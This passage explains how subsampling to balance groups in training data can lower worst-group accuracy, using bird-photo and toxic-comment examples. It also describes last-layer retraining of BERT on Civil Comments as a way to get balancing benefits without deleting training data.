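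Deletion can also do harm without emptying a cell. LaBonte and colleagues used a set of bird photos in which only 184 of 3,682 land birds appeared against water. Randomly deleting land birds to match the number of water birds left about 56 of those photos, and worst-group accuracy fell. The same could happen to a rare group in a comment dataset. If the group had 50 neutral and 20 toxic mentions, the subsampling that Idrissi and colleagues used would leave about 7 neutral and 14 toxic ones.

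These experiments don't establish how many identity mentions must remain, and the minimum probably depends on how varied the abuse is. A developer can at least count the remaining mentions by group and label and check that they still include hard cases.

It may also be possible to get the benefit of balancing without deleting anything from the main training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained BERT on Civil Comments, then retrained only its final layer on half of the validation data (about 22,600 comments), deleting comments from that half to vary the balance. The rest of the network therefore still learned from every abusive and neutral mention of an identity in the full training set. Worst-group accuracy closely matched that from training the whole network on data with the same balance, and average accuracy hardly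 changed. Retraining helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data.
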